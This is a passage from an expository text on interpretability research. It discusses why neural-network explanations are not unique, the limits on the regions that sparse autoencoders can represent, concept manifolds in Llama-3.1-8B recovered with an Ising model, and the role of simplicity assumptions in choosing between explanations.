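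A single neuron shows how so many interpretations can arise. Suppose its activation is the sum of two bits, $x_1 + x_2$, which is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who treats activations above 0.5 as "true" will conclude that the neuron indicates whether at least one bit is 1, while one who uses a cut-off of 1.5 will conclude that it indicates whether both are. If other neurons already provide both facts to the next layer, either interpretation is consistent with the rest of the network. The number of such choices increases with the size of the circuit.

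When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. These counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These are counts from particular networks, not a theorem, and the task was unusually easy, since an explanation has to account for only the four combinations of two bits. Training the same network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, probably because the network had fewer neurons available for each one. That gives some reason to hope that networks trained on harder tasks are less ambiguous. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the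 last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Méloux and colleagues' criteria also leave out some useful evidence. A circuit counts as perfect if it can do the task alone, even if the full network does not rely on it. Requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out would eliminate some of the candidates. In the dispute over permutations, too, the output scores fitted both accounts, and the weights of individual neurons helped to distinguish them. For some purposes, a unique explanation may not be necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

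### The regions a sparse autoencoder can mark out

Sparse autoencoders assume sparsity, which avoids the ambiguity Locatello and colleagues described, but they also make more specific assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked these out in *Projecting Assumptions* by examining where in activation space a feature can be active. For a feature to represent one concept and nothing else, this region has to match the region where the concept occurs.

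In a *ReLU autoencoder*, feature $i$ is active when

$$w_i^\top x + b_i > 0$$

which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same line. The left-hand side at 2 is the average of its values at 1 and 3. If it is positive at 2, it must also be positive at 1 or 3, so no feature can be active for the middle concept alone. Training can't fix this, because the limitation is in the formula. JumpReLU, a common variant with a learned threshold for each feature, has the same limitation.

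A *TopK autoencoder* keeps only the $k$ strongest features. This allows more complicated regions, which mostly separate concepts by angle. But $k$ is the same for every input, whether the concept varies in 2 directions or in 100.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial data. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, and at most 0.5 on a concept that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five concepts varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK autoencoders could account for 80% of a concept's variance only if they kept more features than the concept had directions.

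The researchers then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each feature has a reference point, and the features whose points are nearest to the activation vector become active. The number of active features can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both concepts in the separation test. In a small language model and a vision model, its best features also matched individual concepts more closely than the best features of the other designs did. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts lie at a distance from one another, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best design for every network.

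The limitation applies to single features, and a group of features can still contain the missing information. In the example with three concepts on a line, one feature could be active beyond 1.5 and another beyond 2.5. The middle concept is present exactly when the first is active and the second isn't, so someone who inspected the features one at a time would miss it.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

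Some concepts in language models seem to require groups of features because the concepts vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations for text about days, years, temperatures and colours. The days of the week formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface on which hue and lightness varied smoothly. Mathematicians call such shapes *manifolds*. The shapes also affected the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, for example, the probabilities of the next words changed smoothly.

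An autoencoder could represent the loop of days in two clean ways. It could reserve a few features for the plane that contains the loop and use their strengths to give each day's position on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. Or it could divide the loop into pieces and give each day its own feature, which is one form of *tiling*. A messier possibility is *dilution*, in which many features overlap and no small group describes the whole shape.

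They proved that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose the shape lies in a space of $k$ dimensions, and $k$ of the autoencoder's directions span that space. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two of its directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the reconstruction error is small, an ideal procedure for choosing features will capture the shape. For a loop in a plane, the overlap must be below 1/3. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such directions, or that a real autoencoder will choose features as well as the ideal procedure does.

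Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama's activations, and all those they analysed reconstructed the activations well. But describing a shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. When the shape represented calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The autoencoders had preserved the shape, but it couldn't be seen from any single feature.

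This may also help explain why autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A circle has no natural starting point, so two autoencoders can divide it into different arcs that describe it equally well. As with the rotated size and brightness, the data don't favor either division.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to put the pieces back together without labels. Let $s_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't. They fitted the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

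$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, after allowing for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. If two features describe the same shape, $J_{ij}$ should be far from zero, with either sign. For example, it should be positive for features that jointly capture a plane, and negative for the features for Monday and Tuesday, which are rarely active together.

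The resulting groups included known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had specified, which seemed to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement was. This is a promising example of finding concepts without listing them in advance, although a person still has to work out what each group means. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable when features respond to several things at once, and would prefer autoencoders designed to find curved shapes from the start. Using those would replace the assumption of straight directions with a broader assumption about geometry.

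### Assumptions that don't mention the task

The theorems show that extraction needs some assumption, but the assumption doesn't have to be about the particular task. For example, a researcher can assume that each input involves only a few factors, or that variables lie along straight directions, without knowing whether the network works on arithmetic, proteins or language.

A preference for simple explanations is another general assumption, and it would exclude many of the constructions in the proofs. Addition modulo 113, for example, has 12,769 pairs of inputs, and a variable for the sum has 113 possible values. An alignment map in the form of a complete lookup table would need an entry for every combination of pair and value, or about 1.4 million entries. A rotation of 128 activations has 8,128 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are. A penalty on the size of the map would therefore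 favour the rotation if the two fitted equally well.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not always identify a single one, since many explanations of the small logic network were about equally simple. Simplicity also depends on the language used for the description. The weights for modular multiplication look almost random in numerical order but form smooth waves in discrete-log order. A search for simple patterns would succeed only if its language included discrete-log order or some way of finding it.

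The proofs also don't establish how often training produces the difficult cases. Training might tend to produce networks with a regular structure that a general method can find. Schiffman's algorithmic cores may be an example, because networks with very different weights contained nearly the same small set of rotations. But Bilodeau and colleagues' attributions and Locatello and colleagues' representations did badly on ordinarily trained models. Those models either lacked helpful regularities or had ones that the methods couldn't use.
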